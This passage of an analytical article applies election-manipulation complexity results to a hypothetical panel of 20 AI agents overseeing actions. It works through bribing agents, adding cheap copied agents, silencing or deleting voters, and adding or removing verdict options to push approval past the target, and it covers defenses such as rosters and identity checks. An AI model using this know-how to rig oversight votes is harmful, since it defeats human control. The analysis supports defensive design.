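This method fails when there is a threshold, because a vote for a small partner counts only if that party gets enough other votes. The network would have to give each party either no active votes or at least T, and pipe capacities cannot enforce that. Barr and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard under both coalition-shift and swap prices, even if the manipulator has no favoured party and every voter charges the same amount for each step.

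The proof is a reduction from a version of exact cover that researchers already knew to be NP-hard. The input is a list of elements and a collection of four-element sets, with each element in exactly three of the sets. The question is whether some of the sets together contain every element exactly once.

In one example, the elements are 1 to 8 and the sets are 1234, 5678, 1256, 3478, 1357 and 2468. The reduction turns each set into a coalition party. It adds a large opposition party, O, and 24 filler parties that nobody will vote for, for a total of 31 parties. All 16 voters start out voting for O.

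| Voters | Ballot, from the top |
|---|---|
| 8 element voters, one for each element | O, the three parties whose sets contain the element, the 24 fillers, everyone else |
| 8 fixed voters | O, the 24 fillers, everyone else |

Each step up the ballot costs $1, and the budget is $24. The threshold is four votes, a quarter of the total, and the coalition's target is half of the active votes.

Because of the fillers, most vote changes cost more than the briber can spend. A fixed voter ranks 25 parties above any coalition party, so winning that voter over to the coalition costs at least $25. An element voter will support one of the three parties whose sets contain their element for at most $3, but ranks at least 28 parties above any other coalition party. The briber can therefore afford to win over all eight element voters, but can move each only to one of those three parties.

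Suppose that x of the eight element voters switch. O keeps 16 − x votes, which is at least eight, and the coalition needs at least as many active votes as O. It can get eight only if all eight element voters switch and none of their votes is wasted. A coalition party can attract only the four voters whose elements are in its set, and it needs four votes to reach the threshold, so its votes are wasted unless it attracts all four. The bribe therefore succeeds only if two parties each attract all four of their voters, in which case their sets together contain every element exactly once. Conversely, any exact cover gives a successful bribe, since each voter can move to the party whose set covers their element.

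The table shows five ways of spending the money, assuming that each ballot lists the coalition parties in the order given above.

| New votes of the element voters | Cost | Coalition's active votes | O's votes | Coalition's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 for party 1234; 5, 6, 7, 8 for party 5678 | $8 | 8 | 8 | 50% |
| 1, 2, 5, 6 for party 1256; 3, 4, 7, 8 for party 3478 | $16 | 8 | 8 | 50% |
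| 1, 3, 5, 7 for party 1357; 2, 4, 6, 8 for party 2468 | $24 | 8 | 8 | 50% |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 for party 1234; 5, 6 for party 1256; 7, 8 for party 3478 | $12 | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 1, 2 for party 1234; 3, 4 for party 3478; 5, 6 for party 1256; 7, 8 for party 5678 | $12 | 0 | 8 | 0% |

All five plans win over the same eight voters. In the last plan, the briber bribes half the electorate, but the coalition gets no representation because its votes are split among four parties with two votes each.

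The exact covers are easy to find here because, with only eight elements, anyone can check every pair of sets. If the sets were 1234, 1256, 1357, 2678, 3468 and 4578, each element would still be in three sets, but every two sets would overlap, so there would be no exact cover. The briber could still afford all eight element voters, but at most one coalition party could reach the threshold, and the coalition could get at most four of 12 active votes. With hundreds of elements, any fast method for finding the cheapest bribe could also be used to find exact covers quickly.

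Barr and colleagues reuse the construction for swap prices. Moving a coalition party above any other party costs the same as before, and every other swap costs more than the budget, so the briber can afford the same changes.

The hardness depends on both the threshold and the limits on where each vote can go. If each of the 16 voters sold their whole vote for $3, the briber could buy any eight votes, give them all to party 1234 and reach 50%. The hardness also depends on the coalition having several parties. Barr and colleagues point out that shift bribery with a threshold can still be solved in polynomial time when the briber is promoting a single party, because there is then no risk of spreading the new votes too thinly across parties.

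A panel with four verdicts is too small for these hardness results to matter. Elkind and colleagues prove that, when the number of candidates is fixed, a briber can find the cheapest set of swaps in polynomial time under any rule that treats all voters alike and whose result can be computed quickly. A fixed number of candidates allows only polynomially many collections of ballots, and a flow network gives the cheapest way to reach each one. The same argument works when the aim is a coalition's share. Twenty agents can divide their votes among four verdicts in 1,771 ways, so an attacker who knows the prices can check them all. The exact-cover construction might matter more for a council with dozens of small blocs.

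### Weighted votes

Barr and colleagues give every voter one vote, but a panel's designer might give more weight to agents with a better record. If the agents' prices differ too, the Partition reduction by Faliszewski and colleagues carries over to the joint objective with a target of one half, because two candidates who tie each have half of the vote. Bribery is then NP-hard even when each payment buys the whole vote and there is no threshold. This result also applies to a weighted panel that votes only "approve" or "reject".

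When only the voters' weights differ, the problem is still in P, but buying the heaviest vote first can fail. Faliszewski and colleagues give an example in which candidate a has two voters of weight 4, b has one of weight 5 and p has one of weight 2. If the briber buys the voter of weight 5, p gets 7 and loses to a, who has 8. If the briber instead buys one of the voters of weight 4, p wins with 6, against 4 for a and 5 for b.

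Weights make the problem harder than prices do because a voter's weight still counts after the bribe, while their price no longer matters. The briber therefore has to reassign votes of different weights. Faliszewski and colleagues show the difference with "negative bribery", in which the briber avoids asking anyone to vote for the favoured candidate, so as not to raise suspicion, and can only move votes from strong rivals to weak ones. This problem is in P when voters differ only in price and NP-complete when they differ only in weight. In the proof, the favourite has votes of total weight S, one rival has 2S and another has none. The favourite ties for first place only if the briber splits the strong rival's voters into two groups of equal weight, which is the Partition problem again.

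A threshold could create the same difficulty in a parliamentary election. If two coalition parties are equally far below the threshold, and the bought votes have just enough total weight to lift both over it, the briber must again split those votes into two groups of equal weight.

This kind of hardness depends on large numbers. Faliszewski and colleagues prove that plurality bribery with both weights and prices is in P if either the total weight or the total price is bounded by a fixed power of the number of voters. An algorithm can then use a table with one row for each possible total instead of searching through all sets of voters. If 20 agents have whole-number weights from 1 to 10, their total weight is at most 200, so the table has at most 201 rows. Faliszewski has also used this result to build a polynomial-time method that finds a bribe whose cost is as close to the minimum as the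 briber wants, even when the numbers are large.

### Borda scoring

When an agent returns a full ranking, a designer can count more than its first choice. Under the Borda count with m parties, each ballot gives m − 1 points to its top party, m − 2 to the next, and so on down to zero. Barr and colleagues analyse elections in which parties receive seats in proportion to these points, and a threshold removes any party with too small a share of the points. The results are the same with and without a favoured party.

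| Price structure | One vote each, no threshold | One vote each, threshold | Borda, no threshold | Borda, threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One price for all | P | P | P | NP-hard |
| Price per voter | P | P | P | NP-hard |
| Swap prices | P | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Coalition-shift prices | P | NP-hard | P | NP-hard |

The polynomial cases under Borda use another dynamic program. For each voter, it finds the lowest price of a ballot that gives exactly k₁ points to the favoured party and k₂ to its partners. It then adds the voters one at a time and keeps the lowest price for each pair of totals. The number of pairs stays manageable because each ballot distributes only m(m − 1)/2 points.

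With swap prices, finding the best way to bribe even one voter can be hard. Barr and colleagues prove this by reduction from minimum bisection, the problem of dividing a network into two equal halves with as few links as possible between them. In their election, a single voter ranks an opposition party first, and each point of the network corresponds to two coalition parties further down the ballot. The budget lets the briber move the parties for half of the points above the opposition party. The swap prices add $1 for every link between a point whose parties move up and a point whose parties stay behind, so the cheapest way to rearrange the ballot also gives the division of the network with the fewest links between the halves.

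With a threshold, Borda bribery is NP-hard even if every voter charges the same price for their whole vote. This proof also uses exact cover, but the briber wants to push opposition parties below the threshold instead of rescuing coalition parties. Each element is an opposition party just above the threshold, and each set has a voter who ranks its four parties at the top. Bribing that voter to move the four parties down the ballot puts them all below the threshold. The briber wants to remove every opposition party but can afford only one voter for every four parties, so the chosen sets must not overlap. The table can deal with each party separately under plurality, where a bought ballot takes one vote from one party, but a Borda ballot changes the points of many parties at once.

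Faliszewski and colleagues found a similar contrast in elections with one winner and a fixed number of candidates. With at least three candidates, Borda bribery is NP-complete when voters differ in weight, even if they all have the same price, but it is in P when they differ only in price.

On an unweighted panel with four verdicts, Borda scoring would not make the cheapest attack hard to find either. The 20 agents give out six points each, so the total is always 120, and no verdict can get more than 60. That leaves fewer than 227,000 possible sets of totals, and a program could work through them one agent at a time, trying all 24 rankings for each agent.

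In *Continuous Computational Social Choice*, Koutecký, Melissinos and colleagues (2026) ask how much of the hardness in elections with one winner comes from voters being indivisible. They replace the voters with a continuum, so that the briber can buy any fraction of a group of voters who share the same ballot and prices. Borda bribery with a price per voter is NP-hard with ordinary voters but solvable in polynomial time with a continuum. With unrestricted swap prices, it stays NP-hard in the continuum, even if only one group is open to bribes. This fits Barr and colleagues' proof, which uses a single voter, so all the difficulty lies in rearranging one ballot.

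The exact-cover argument for plurality with a threshold also holds after this change, although Koutecký and colleagues do not study parliaments. If each of the 16 voters became a group of a million people, the briber could still win only four groups cheaply for party 1234, and the party would still need practically all of their members to pass the threshold. The briber could now afford a few of the fixed voters, but adding more filler parties to the ballot would make those voters too expensive to be useful.

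## Adding and removing voters

Unlike bribery, adding or deleting agents can change the number of votes needed to reach the threshold, which is 15% of the voters. On the panel of 20 agents, the threshold is exactly three votes, but 15% of 21 is 3.15, so a panel of 21 requires four. The table shows every way of adding or deleting one agent.

| Change | Votes needed to count | Approve | Approve with logging | Hold | Reject | Coalition's share of active votes |
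|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 8 of 18 (44%) |
| Add approve | 4 | 9 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 9 of 16 (56%) |
| Add approve with logging | 4 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 8 of 15 (53%) |
| Add reject | 4 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 8 of 16 (50%) |
| Add hold | 4 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 8 of 19 (42%) |
| Delete hold | 3 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 8 of 15 (53%) |
| Delete reject | 3 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 8 of 17 (47%) |
| Delete approve with logging | 3 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 8 of 18 (44%) |
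| Delete approve | 3 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 7 of 17 (41%) |

Even an extra "reject" vote helps the coalition, raising its share from 44% to 50%. The new agent gives the opposition one more vote but also raises the threshold to four, so the three "hold" votes no longer count. A chair who wants the coalition to reach 50%, and whose only spare agent always votes "reject", could succeed by adding that agent.

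Adding or deleting one agent is not enough to reach the panel's 60% target. To succeed by addition, the chair needs to add at least two agents that vote "approve with logging", which gives the coalition 12 of 19 active votes (63%). To succeed by deletion, the chair needs to remove at least three agents, one voting "hold" and two voting "reject", which leaves the coalition with 8 of 13 (62%). A briber needed to change only one vote. If the designer had set the threshold at three votes instead of 15%, the chair would have to add five agents, because the "hold" votes would still count.

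Jumps this large are characteristic of small panels. One more voter can also raise the threshold by one vote in a national election, but this matters only if a party had exactly met the old threshold.

### Separate pools of voters

Barr and colleagues prove that a chair can find the cheapest set of voters to add or delete in polynomial time, with or without a threshold and a favoured party. They extend algorithms that Put and Faliszewski published in 2016 for a chair who promotes a single party. A chair who promotes a coalition has more options to search, because the new votes can be split among its parties in many ways. Put and Faliszewski also found that several of their problems become NP-hard when there is a threshold and parties receive seats according to Borda points.

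The algorithm tries each possible number r of added voters in turn. Once it has fixed r, it knows the threshold:

T_r = τ(n + r), rounded up

Each unregistered voter supports one party, and the chair cannot change that. The supporters of the favoured party, of its partners and of the opposition therefore form separate pools. Voters for the same party differ only in what they cost to add, so the algorithm sorts each party's voters by cost. The lowest total cost of giving party i exactly s more votes, written cost(i, s), is the sum of the s lowest costs on that party's list.

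If party i starts with Nᵢ votes, then after s additions its active votes are

aᵢ(s) = Nᵢ + s if that is at least T_r, and 0 otherwise

Leaving the favoured party aside for the moment, let f(i, ℓ, o, s) be the lowest price of adding s voters for the first i parties so that the partners among them have ℓ active votes and the opposition parties have o. For an opposition party i,

f(i, ℓ, o, s) = the minimum, over all s′ from 0 to s, of cost(i, s′) + f(i − 1, ℓ, o − aᵢ(s′), s − s′)

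For a partner, the algorithm subtracts aᵢ(s′) from ℓ instead of from o. It then gives the remaining r − s voters to the favoured party and checks both objectives and the budget. The table has to include the opposition because adding an opponent sometimes helps, as the extra "reject" vote showed.

(The formula that Barr and colleagues print also lets the algorithm leave out a party without checking that the party is below the threshold. On the panel, it could then ignore the seven "reject" votes. The definition of aᵢ(s) above closes this gap, and the theorem stands.)

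With m parties and N voters in total, registered and unregistered, the table for each value of r has about m · N³ entries, and each entry is a minimum over at most about N choices. Computing the tables for all values of r takes about m · N⁵ steps.

Suppose the chair has six spare agents. Three would vote "approve" and cost $1, $1 and $6 to add, two would vote "approve with logging" and cost $2 and $3, and one would vote "reject" and costs $1. Adding the two cheapest "approve" agents brings the coalition to 10 of 17 active votes, or 59%, which just misses the target. The cheapest successful plan is to add both "approve with logging" agents for $5. If the chair also wanted "approve" to hold at least three quarters of the coalition's votes, that plan would fail, because "approve" would have only 8 of the coalition's 12 votes. The cheapest plan that meets both conditions is to add all three "approve"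 agents for $8.

### Deletion as addition

Barr and colleagues handle deletion with the same algorithm. They start from an empty election, put all the original voters in the pool of voters who can be added, and let the chair add back the ones to keep. If deleting voter v costs cost(v), then adding v back costs −cost(v), and the new budget is B − cost(V), where cost(V) is the total cost of deleting every voter.

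Suppose it costs $1 to delete each of the 20 agents and the chair has $3. Deleting all of them would cost $20, so the new budget is $3 − $20 = −$17. Adding an agent back costs −$1, so the chair has to add back at least 17, which is the same as deleting at most three. When the prices differ, the sorted lists start with the agents that are most expensive to delete, and the chair keeps those.

A chair can work out which voters to add or remove by counting, because each ballot adds one vote to one party. Other voting rules can make voter control hard. Parkes and Xia (2012), in *A Complexity-of-Strategic-Behavior Comparison between Schulze's Rule and Ranked Pairs*, study ranked pairs, a rule that builds a ranking from head-to-head contests, starting with the most decisive. They prove that control by adding votes and control by deleting votes are both NP-hard under this rule, although both are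 easy under plurality. Switching to ranked pairs would give a panel with four verdicts little protection, because a chair who can add up to five agents has at most 118,755 combinations of rankings to try.

### The price of an extra voter

In a national election, a chair who wants another voter has to find a citizen and register them, but anyone who can run an AI agent can run a second copy of it. An open panel, which accepts a verdict from any agent that connects, therefore has an almost unlimited supply of spoiler voters.

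Parkes and Xia treat control by adding votes as equivalent to false-name manipulation, in which one participant votes several times under invented identities. But an attacker who invents voters has the advantage of also deciding how each of them votes.

Copying also changes how costs grow, since the first fake agent may take some work to set up and the next hundred almost none. The algorithm for adding voters still works because it uses only the total cost of giving each party a certain number of votes, though it assumes that voters are added individually, not in groups that mix supporters of different parties.

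Adding an honest copy of a voter can help that voter much less than a single well-chosen insincere ballot. In *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?*, Berker, Conitzer and colleagues (2026) ask how many truthful copies of a voter must join a single-winner election to give that voter a result at least as good as its best insincere ballot would. In the earlier nine-voter election, A and B had four votes each, and the ninth voter could elect B by voting for B instead of its favourite, C. If three honest copies of that voter joined, A, B and C would tie on four votes each, and A would still win alphabetically. A fourth copy would give C five votes and the win.

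Four copies is also the worst case for nine voters under plurality. Berker and colleagues prove that, with n voters, a lie can be worth at most (n − 1)/2 copies, rounded up. Under the Borda count the maximum is m − 2 for m candidates, however many voters there are. They also prove that no rule that treats all voters alike and gives every candidate some way to win can guarantee a lower maximum for electorates of every size. With 20 voters and four candidates, a lie can be worth ten copies under plurality but at most two under Borda. Berker and colleagues count this in Borda's favour, since it gives voters less reason to lie. On a panel that anyone can join, it also means that two copies are enough to match the best lie.

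### Rules that make extra votes useless

A voting rule is false-name-proof if no participant ever gains by voting more than once. Majority rule is not false-name-proof. *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* (Conitzer and Yokoo, 2010) gives an example in which one agent prefers A and two prefer B. The first agent invents two more identities, and A wins by three votes to two.

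With two options, the best false-name-proof rule that treats both alike picks an option if everyone votes for it and otherwise flips a fair coin. Someone who prefers A has a reason to vote once, to force the coin toss when everybody else supports B, but a second vote changes nothing. The drawback is that a majority of 100 votes to one still has only a 50% chance of winning. With more than two options, the rule first picks two at random, regardless of the votes, and then proceeds in the same way.

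An oversight panel can treat approval and rejection differently, which allows a more useful rule. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (2025) recounts a result by Fioravanti and Massó about groups that decide which of several objects to accept. They found that, for a restricted class of preferences, if a rule is false-name-proof, gives nobody a reason to lie and can produce any selection of objects, then each object needs either a single vote or everyone's vote to be accepted. If a panel votes only on one proposed action and requires everyone's vote, a single objection blocks the action no matter how many extra approvals are added.

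Under this rule, a chair on the 20-agent panel would have to delete all ten agents that voted "hold" or "reject", instead of three. But one faulty agent could block every action, and so could an attacker who added a single agent.

Another way round the problem is to make extra votes cost something. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, give each participant one free vote and charge c for each further one, where winning is worth 1. Under their rule a unanimous vote is decisive. If both options have votes and A has at least as many as B, A wins with probability

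½ + c · (votes for A − votes for B), up to a maximum of 1

One more vote never raises a side's chance of winning by more than c, so it is never worth buying. With c = 0.15, a lead of five votes to three gives A an 80% chance of winning. When c is ½ or more, the rule is the same as majority rule. Wagman and Conitzer also prove that if voters' preferences are drawn independently from the same distribution, the chance that the rule picks the majority's choice approaches 1 as the electorate grows, because very close results become rare.

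This works badly when the panel is small and copies are cheap. If another agent costs $1 and the action is worth $100 to the attacker, c is 0.01. An action the panel rejected 12 to 8 would still go ahead 46% of the time.

Voters who collude can still profit from extra votes. In a two-all tie with c = 0.15, A's two supporters can each buy one extra vote and raise A's chance from 50% to 80%, so each pays 0.15 for a gain of 0.30. To prevent this, Wagman and Conitzer have to divide the effect of each extra vote by the number of supporters who could share its cost. The five-to-three lead then gives only a 59% chance of winning, and the rule no longer approaches majority rule in large electorates. With c = 0.1 and between a third and two thirds of voters expected to favour A, it picks the minority's choice at least 40% of the time in the limit. Agents that work for the same operator could split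 such costs without negotiating, so the weaker guarantee is the relevant one for them.

### Checking identities

Websites often limit fake accounts with CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for computers. CAPTCHAs don't help on a panel whose legitimate voters are computers. In *Evaluating Resistance to False-Name Manipulations in Elections*, Waggoner, Xia and Conitzer (2012) assume that an organiser can limit false names but not eliminate them. In their model, each voter independently draws a number of identities from a distribution that the choice of limiting method can influence. They propose a statistical test of whether the result is correct. The independence assumption fits a crowd of voters who each cheat a little better than it fits one attacker who floods a panel with copies.

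*Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness* (Conitzer, 2007) shows that an organiser can check only some voters' identities, and works out how many checks are enough. In a majority vote with two options, the organiser asks for proof of identity from one more winning voter than there are losing votes. If "approve" leads by 12 votes to 8, the organiser checks 9 of the 12 "approve" voters. The organiser removes any voter who fails to respond and starts again with the remaining votes.

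To turn a defeat or a tie into this lead of four, a cheat would have had to cast at least five of the 12 votes. The organiser leaves only three votes unchecked, so they would check at least two of the cheat's votes, and the cheat can prove only one identity. Conitzer and Yokoo's general condition is that the organiser must check at least two votes in every group that a single cheat could have cast to their advantage.

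### A fixed roster

An organisation that runs its own panel can go further and fix the membership in advance. It lists the 20 agents, gives each a cryptographic key and accepts one signed verdict per key. An outsider can still copy agents as easily as before, but the copies have no votes, so the outsider's pool of spoiler voters is empty.

The roster forces the outsider to spend the budget on something other than running copies. Getting another agent onto the roster means deceiving or corrupting whoever maintains it, which probably costs far more. Stealing a listed agent's key changes an existing vote, so it counts as bribery in the model. The roster therefore blocks the attack that needed two added agents but not the cheaper one, which needed a single changed vote. The keys prove only which listed agent sent a verdict, so two listed agents may still be the same AI model.

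An attacker may also be able to delete voters by making agents crash or miss the deadline. If the approving verdicts need 60% of the active votes, silencing one "hold" agent and two "reject" agents lets the action pass. Silencing opponents achieves nothing if the approving verdicts need 12 votes from the 20 places on the roster, however many agents respond. But this fixed threshold makes obstruction easier, since an action with exactly 12 supporters fails if an attacker silences one of them.

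## Adding and removing options on the ballot

Whoever writes the instructions for an oversight panel decides which verdicts its members can return, and can change the result without tampering with any agent. In the election model, this person is a chair who controls the parties. The chair can add or delete parties in either the coalition or the opposition, so Barr and colleagues distinguish four kinds of party control. The chair can make at most k changes, and each counts equally toward that limit.

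| Change to the ballot | J, no threshold | J, threshold | J+F, no threshold | J+F, threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete coalition parties | Immune | W[1]-hard | W[1]-hard | W[1]-hard |
| Delete opposition parties | W[1]-hard | W[1]-hard | W[1]-hard | W[1]-hard |
| Add coalition parties | W[2]-hard | W[2]-hard | W[2]-hard | W[2]-hard |
| Add opposition parties | Immune | W[2]-hard | W[2]-hard | W[2]-hard |

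Adding and deleting voters was computationally easy in every version of the problem, but no polynomial-time algorithm is known for any kind of party control when voters can have arbitrary rankings.

### The two immune cases

When a party leaves the ballot, its supporters move elsewhere and everyone else votes as before, so no remaining party loses votes. When a party joins, it can only take votes from existing parties, so none of them gains any.

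The number of voters is fixed, and without a threshold every vote counts. The chair cannot raise the coalition's share by deleting coalition parties, because no opposition party loses a vote. Adding opposition parties cannot raise it either, because no coalition party gains a vote.

A chair with a favoured party can still benefit from both changes. Deleting a partner may move its votes to the favourite. Adding an opposition party may take votes from the partners, which shrinks the coalition but gives the favourite a larger share of it. In one of Barr and colleagues' proofs, the coalition starts with every vote and the favourite has a quarter of them. The parties the chair adds take half of the coalition's votes, all from the partner, so the favourite ends up with half of the coalition's remaining votes.

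### How a threshold ends immunity

The immunity proof assumes that every vote counts, but some votes on the panel of 20 agents don't. The table compares four changes to that panel's ballot. The first added verdict, "ask for an explanation", is on the opposing side, and one of the three agents that voted "hold" switches to it. The second, "approve after a backup", is on the approving side, and all three switch to it.

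| Change | Votes after the change | Coalition's share with the threshold | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Approve 8, approve with logging 2, hold 3, reject 7 | 8 of 18 (44%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Delete "approve with logging" | Approve 10, hold 3, reject 7 | 10 of 20 (50%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Add "ask for an explanation" | Approve 8, approve with logging 2, hold 2, ask 1, reject 7 | 8 of 15 (53%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
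| Delete "hold" | Approve 8, approve with logging 5, reject 7 | 13 of 20 (65%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| Add "approve after a backup" | Approve 8, approve with logging 2, backup 3, reject 7 | 11 of 18 (61%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |

The manipulator gains by deleting one of their own options, "approve with logging", because its two wasted votes move to "approve". Adding an opposing option helps even more, because it splits the "hold" votes into groups of two and one, both below the threshold. Without a threshold, neither change makes any difference.

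Only the last two changes reach the panel's 60% target, and they do so with or without a threshold. The elections are never immune to these two kinds of control.

### Deleting opposition parties and the clique problem

Barr and colleagues prove that deleting opposition parties is hard by a reduction from the clique problem, which asks whether a group contains k people who are all friends with one another. Suppose five people have the six friendships drawn here.

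```
Ben ---- Ada ---- Eva
   \      |        |
     \    |        |
       \ Cleo --- Dev
```

The reduction creates one opposition party for each person, one voter for each friendship, and a coalition that consists of a single party, p. The Ada–Ben voter ranks the Ada party first, the Ben party second and p third, and the other voters follow the same pattern. There is no threshold. To test whether the network contains three mutual friends, the reduction lets the chair delete three parties and sets the target at three of the six votes.

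Nobody votes for p at first. A voter moves to p only if the chair deletes both parties ranked above it, so p receives one vote for each friendship between people whose parties were deleted.

| Parties deleted | Voters who move to p | p's share |
|---|---|---|
| Ada, Ben, Cleo | Ada–Ben, Ada–Cleo, Ben–Cleo | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| Ada, Cleo, Dev | Ada–Cleo, Cleo–Dev | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| Ada, Ben, Eva | Ada–Ben, Ada–Eva | 2 of 6 (33%) |
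| Ben, Dev, Eva | Dev–Eva | 1 of 6 (17%) |

The reduction sets the target at k(k − 1)/2 votes, one for each pair among k people. The chair can reach this target by deleting k people if and only if they are all friends with one another, which makes them a clique. If Ada and Ben were not friends, the network would have no three mutual friends. The election would then have five voters, and p could get at most two of the three votes it needs.

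The chair cannot find the answer by making one good deletion at a time. Every voter ranks two parties above p, so no single deletion gives p a vote, and the chair cannot choose the first deletion by comparing how many votes each one gains. Because this coalition has only one party, the difficulty also does not come from dividing votes among partners, as it did in shift bribery with a threshold.

### Adding coalition parties and the dominating set problem

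The reduction for adding coalition parties starts from dominating set, the problem of choosing k people so that everyone else is a friend of at least one of them. The ballot begins with p and one opposition party, o. The chair has five spoiler parties, one for each person in the network, all in the coalition.

There are now two voters for each person. The first ranks the parties of that person and their friends at the top, then o, then p. The second always votes for o. All ten votes therefore go to o at first, and the chair needs to win five of them. Since the second voters never switch, the chair has to win over all five first voters. Ben's first voter, for example, switches if the chair adds the party of Ben, Ada or Cleo.

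| Parties added | First-group voters who stay with o | Coalition's share |
|---|---|---|
| Ada, Dev | None | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Ben, Cleo | Eva's | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Dev, Eva | Ben's | 4 of 10 (40%) |
| Ada only | Dev's | 4 of 10 (40%) |

The additions succeed exactly when every person is in the chosen group or has a friend in it. Ada and Dev form such a group. A chair who could add only one party would fail, because nobody in the network is friends with everyone else.

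The same network illustrates how Barr and colleagues prove hardness for the two changes that are immune without a threshold. For adding opposition parties, they use 25 voters and a threshold of 40%, or ten votes. Ten voters always support p and ten always support o. The other five, one for each person, rank the parties of that person and their friends, which now belong to the opposition, above o. At first p has 10 of 25 votes. If the chair adds the Ada and Dev parties, all five leave o for parties that miss the threshold, so p has 10 of the 20 votes that still count. If even one of the five stays with o, p has 10 of 21 and misses its target of one half.

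In the example for deleting coalition parties, there are 21 voters, and a party needs nine votes for them to count as active. The opposition has exactly nine, p has six, and the six friendship voters support small coalition parties that can never reach nine, so the coalition starts with no active votes. Deleting Ada, Ben and Cleo raises p to nine votes and gives the coalition half of the active votes. Deleting any other three small parties leaves p with at most eight votes, so the coalition still has no active votes.

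### What the W classes add

NP-hardness alone would not rule out a fixed-parameter algorithm that finds small changes quickly even on a long ballot. W[1]-hardness is evidence that no such algorithm exists. The clique reduction shows W[1]-hardness because it turns a search for a clique of size k into a search for k deletions, keeping k the same.

The chair can still try every group of k options, but only when k is very small. On a ballot of 1,000 options, there are about 166 million ways to delete three and eight trillion ways to delete five. A computer that checked a billion groups a second would need a little over two hours to check every group of five and about eight million years to check every group of ten.

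The evidence that adding parties is hard is stronger than the evidence that deleting them is, because adding parties is W[2]-hard. If someone found a fixed-parameter algorithm for clique, we would lose the evidence that deleting parties is hard, but adding parties would still be hard as long as dominating set is.

The evidence that dominating set is hard has also weakened, however. Marx (2021), in *Modern Lower Bound Techniques in Database Theory and Constraint Satisfaction*, explains that an algorithm that finds a dominating set of k people noticeably faster than nᵏ, for some k of at least three, would refute the strong exponential time hypothesis. That hypothesis implies the ordinary exponential time hypothesis, so OpenAI's algorithm of October 2026 refuted both, though it provides no faster way to find dominating sets. Marx also argues that such reductions are useful even to people who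 doubt the assumption behind them, because they show where the difficulty lies. A general method for rigging ballots by deletion would require a faster algorithm for clique, and no special feature of elections would help in finding one.

### Verdicts in order of strictness

Both reductions need voters with very varied rankings. Verdicts on an action, however, often have a natural order, from "approve" through "approve with logging" and "hold" to "reject", and an agent that wants one of them may rank the others by how close they are to it. *Control for Coalitions in Parliamentary Elections* (Barr, Hartman and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same team, studies this case without a threshold. Parties and voters are points on a line, and each voter ranks the parties by distance. Four verdicts have six pairwise midpoints, so at most seven of the 24 possible rankings can occur.

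Most of the hardness results then no longer hold. If the coalition's parties are neighbours on the line, the election is either immune to each kind of party control or the control problem is solvable in polynomial time, even with a favoured party. A chair who wants to add coalition parties never needs to add more than two, because the leftmost and rightmost of any group win the coalition as many votes as the whole group does. Any voter who would have picked a party in the middle still prefers one of the two ends to every opposition party.

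Deletion is just as simple, because a voter whose party is deleted moves to the next one on the left or right. If the approving verdicts are at the lenient end of the scale, a chair who only wants to raise their joint share should delete the k mildest opposing verdicts. On the panel of 20, a chair allowed one deletion should therefore delete "hold", the change that gave the coalition 65%.

If the coalition's parties are scattered along the line, the joint objective is still easy. The favoured-party version is NP-hard only when the input gives the number of voters with each ranking instead of listing each voter, which lets a short input describe an enormous electorate. A panel of agents is too small for this hardness to matter. Some verdicts don't fit on a line, though. For example, "Ask for an explanation" might appeal to both the strictest and the most lenient agents.

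### Short ballots

Even without a natural order, an oversight panel usually chooses among too few verdicts for party control to be hard. Barr and colleagues note that the problem is trivially fixed-parameter tractable in the number of parties. With m options, counting spoilers, there are at most 2ᵐ possible ballots, and the chair can count the votes under each one. Six verdicts give 64 subsets, including the empty one, and 20 give about a million.

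A chair with no limit on deletions can delete every opposing option, without searching for the right ones to delete. The limit k therefore represents whatever restrains the chair, which on a panel is probably the risk that somebody notices. A missing "reject" would be hard to overlook on a list of six verdicts, but ten deletions from a list of thousands of options might go unnoticed.

### Long lists of plans or answers

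Chen, Faliszewski and colleagues (2014), in *Elections with Few Voters*, argue that elections with few voters and many candidates deserve more attention. Their examples include a hiring committee with hundreds of applicants and a group of software agents choosing a holiday for their owners. Somebody usually shortens such a list before the vote, and could remove options that hurt their favourite's chances. *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners* (2025) suggests measuring this kind of control by the number of options the organiser keeps, since a shortlist is short even when hundreds of options are deleted.

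An oversight panel would face a long list if it had to choose among many candidate plans instead of judging just one. The coalition would then be the set of plans that serve the attacker. AI systems already select answers in this way, though for quality rather than safety. Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, use a panel of AI verifiers to choose among eight candidate solutions, which have only 256 subsets. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, study pools of up to 16 answers, which have up to 65,536 subsets. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, generate up to 5,000 programs for each part of a programming problem, and no computer could check every subset of 5,000 programs.

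A long list of options alone doesn't make the attack hard to find. The clique reduction needs a voter for every friendship, so it also needs a large electorate. Chen and colleagues prove that deleting candidates in single-winner plurality elections is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of voters. Something similar holds for a coalition on the panel of 20. Without a threshold, a chair who wants 12 votes can go through all 125,970 groups of 12 agents and check which opposing options stand in the way of each group, however long the list is.

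Designers with thousands of options also have good reasons not to hold a plurality vote. Samadi and colleagues group together programs that behave identically on test inputs, then ask a language model to compare representatives of the groups two at a time. This scored 447 out of 600 at the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics. Ranking the groups by a majority vote over their programs' outputs scored 314, barely more than the 300 from picking programs at random. Guan and Du likewise hold a knockout tournament in which the verifiers vote on one pair at a time. The party-control theorems don't cover tournaments, where adding or deleting an option can also change which options are paired.

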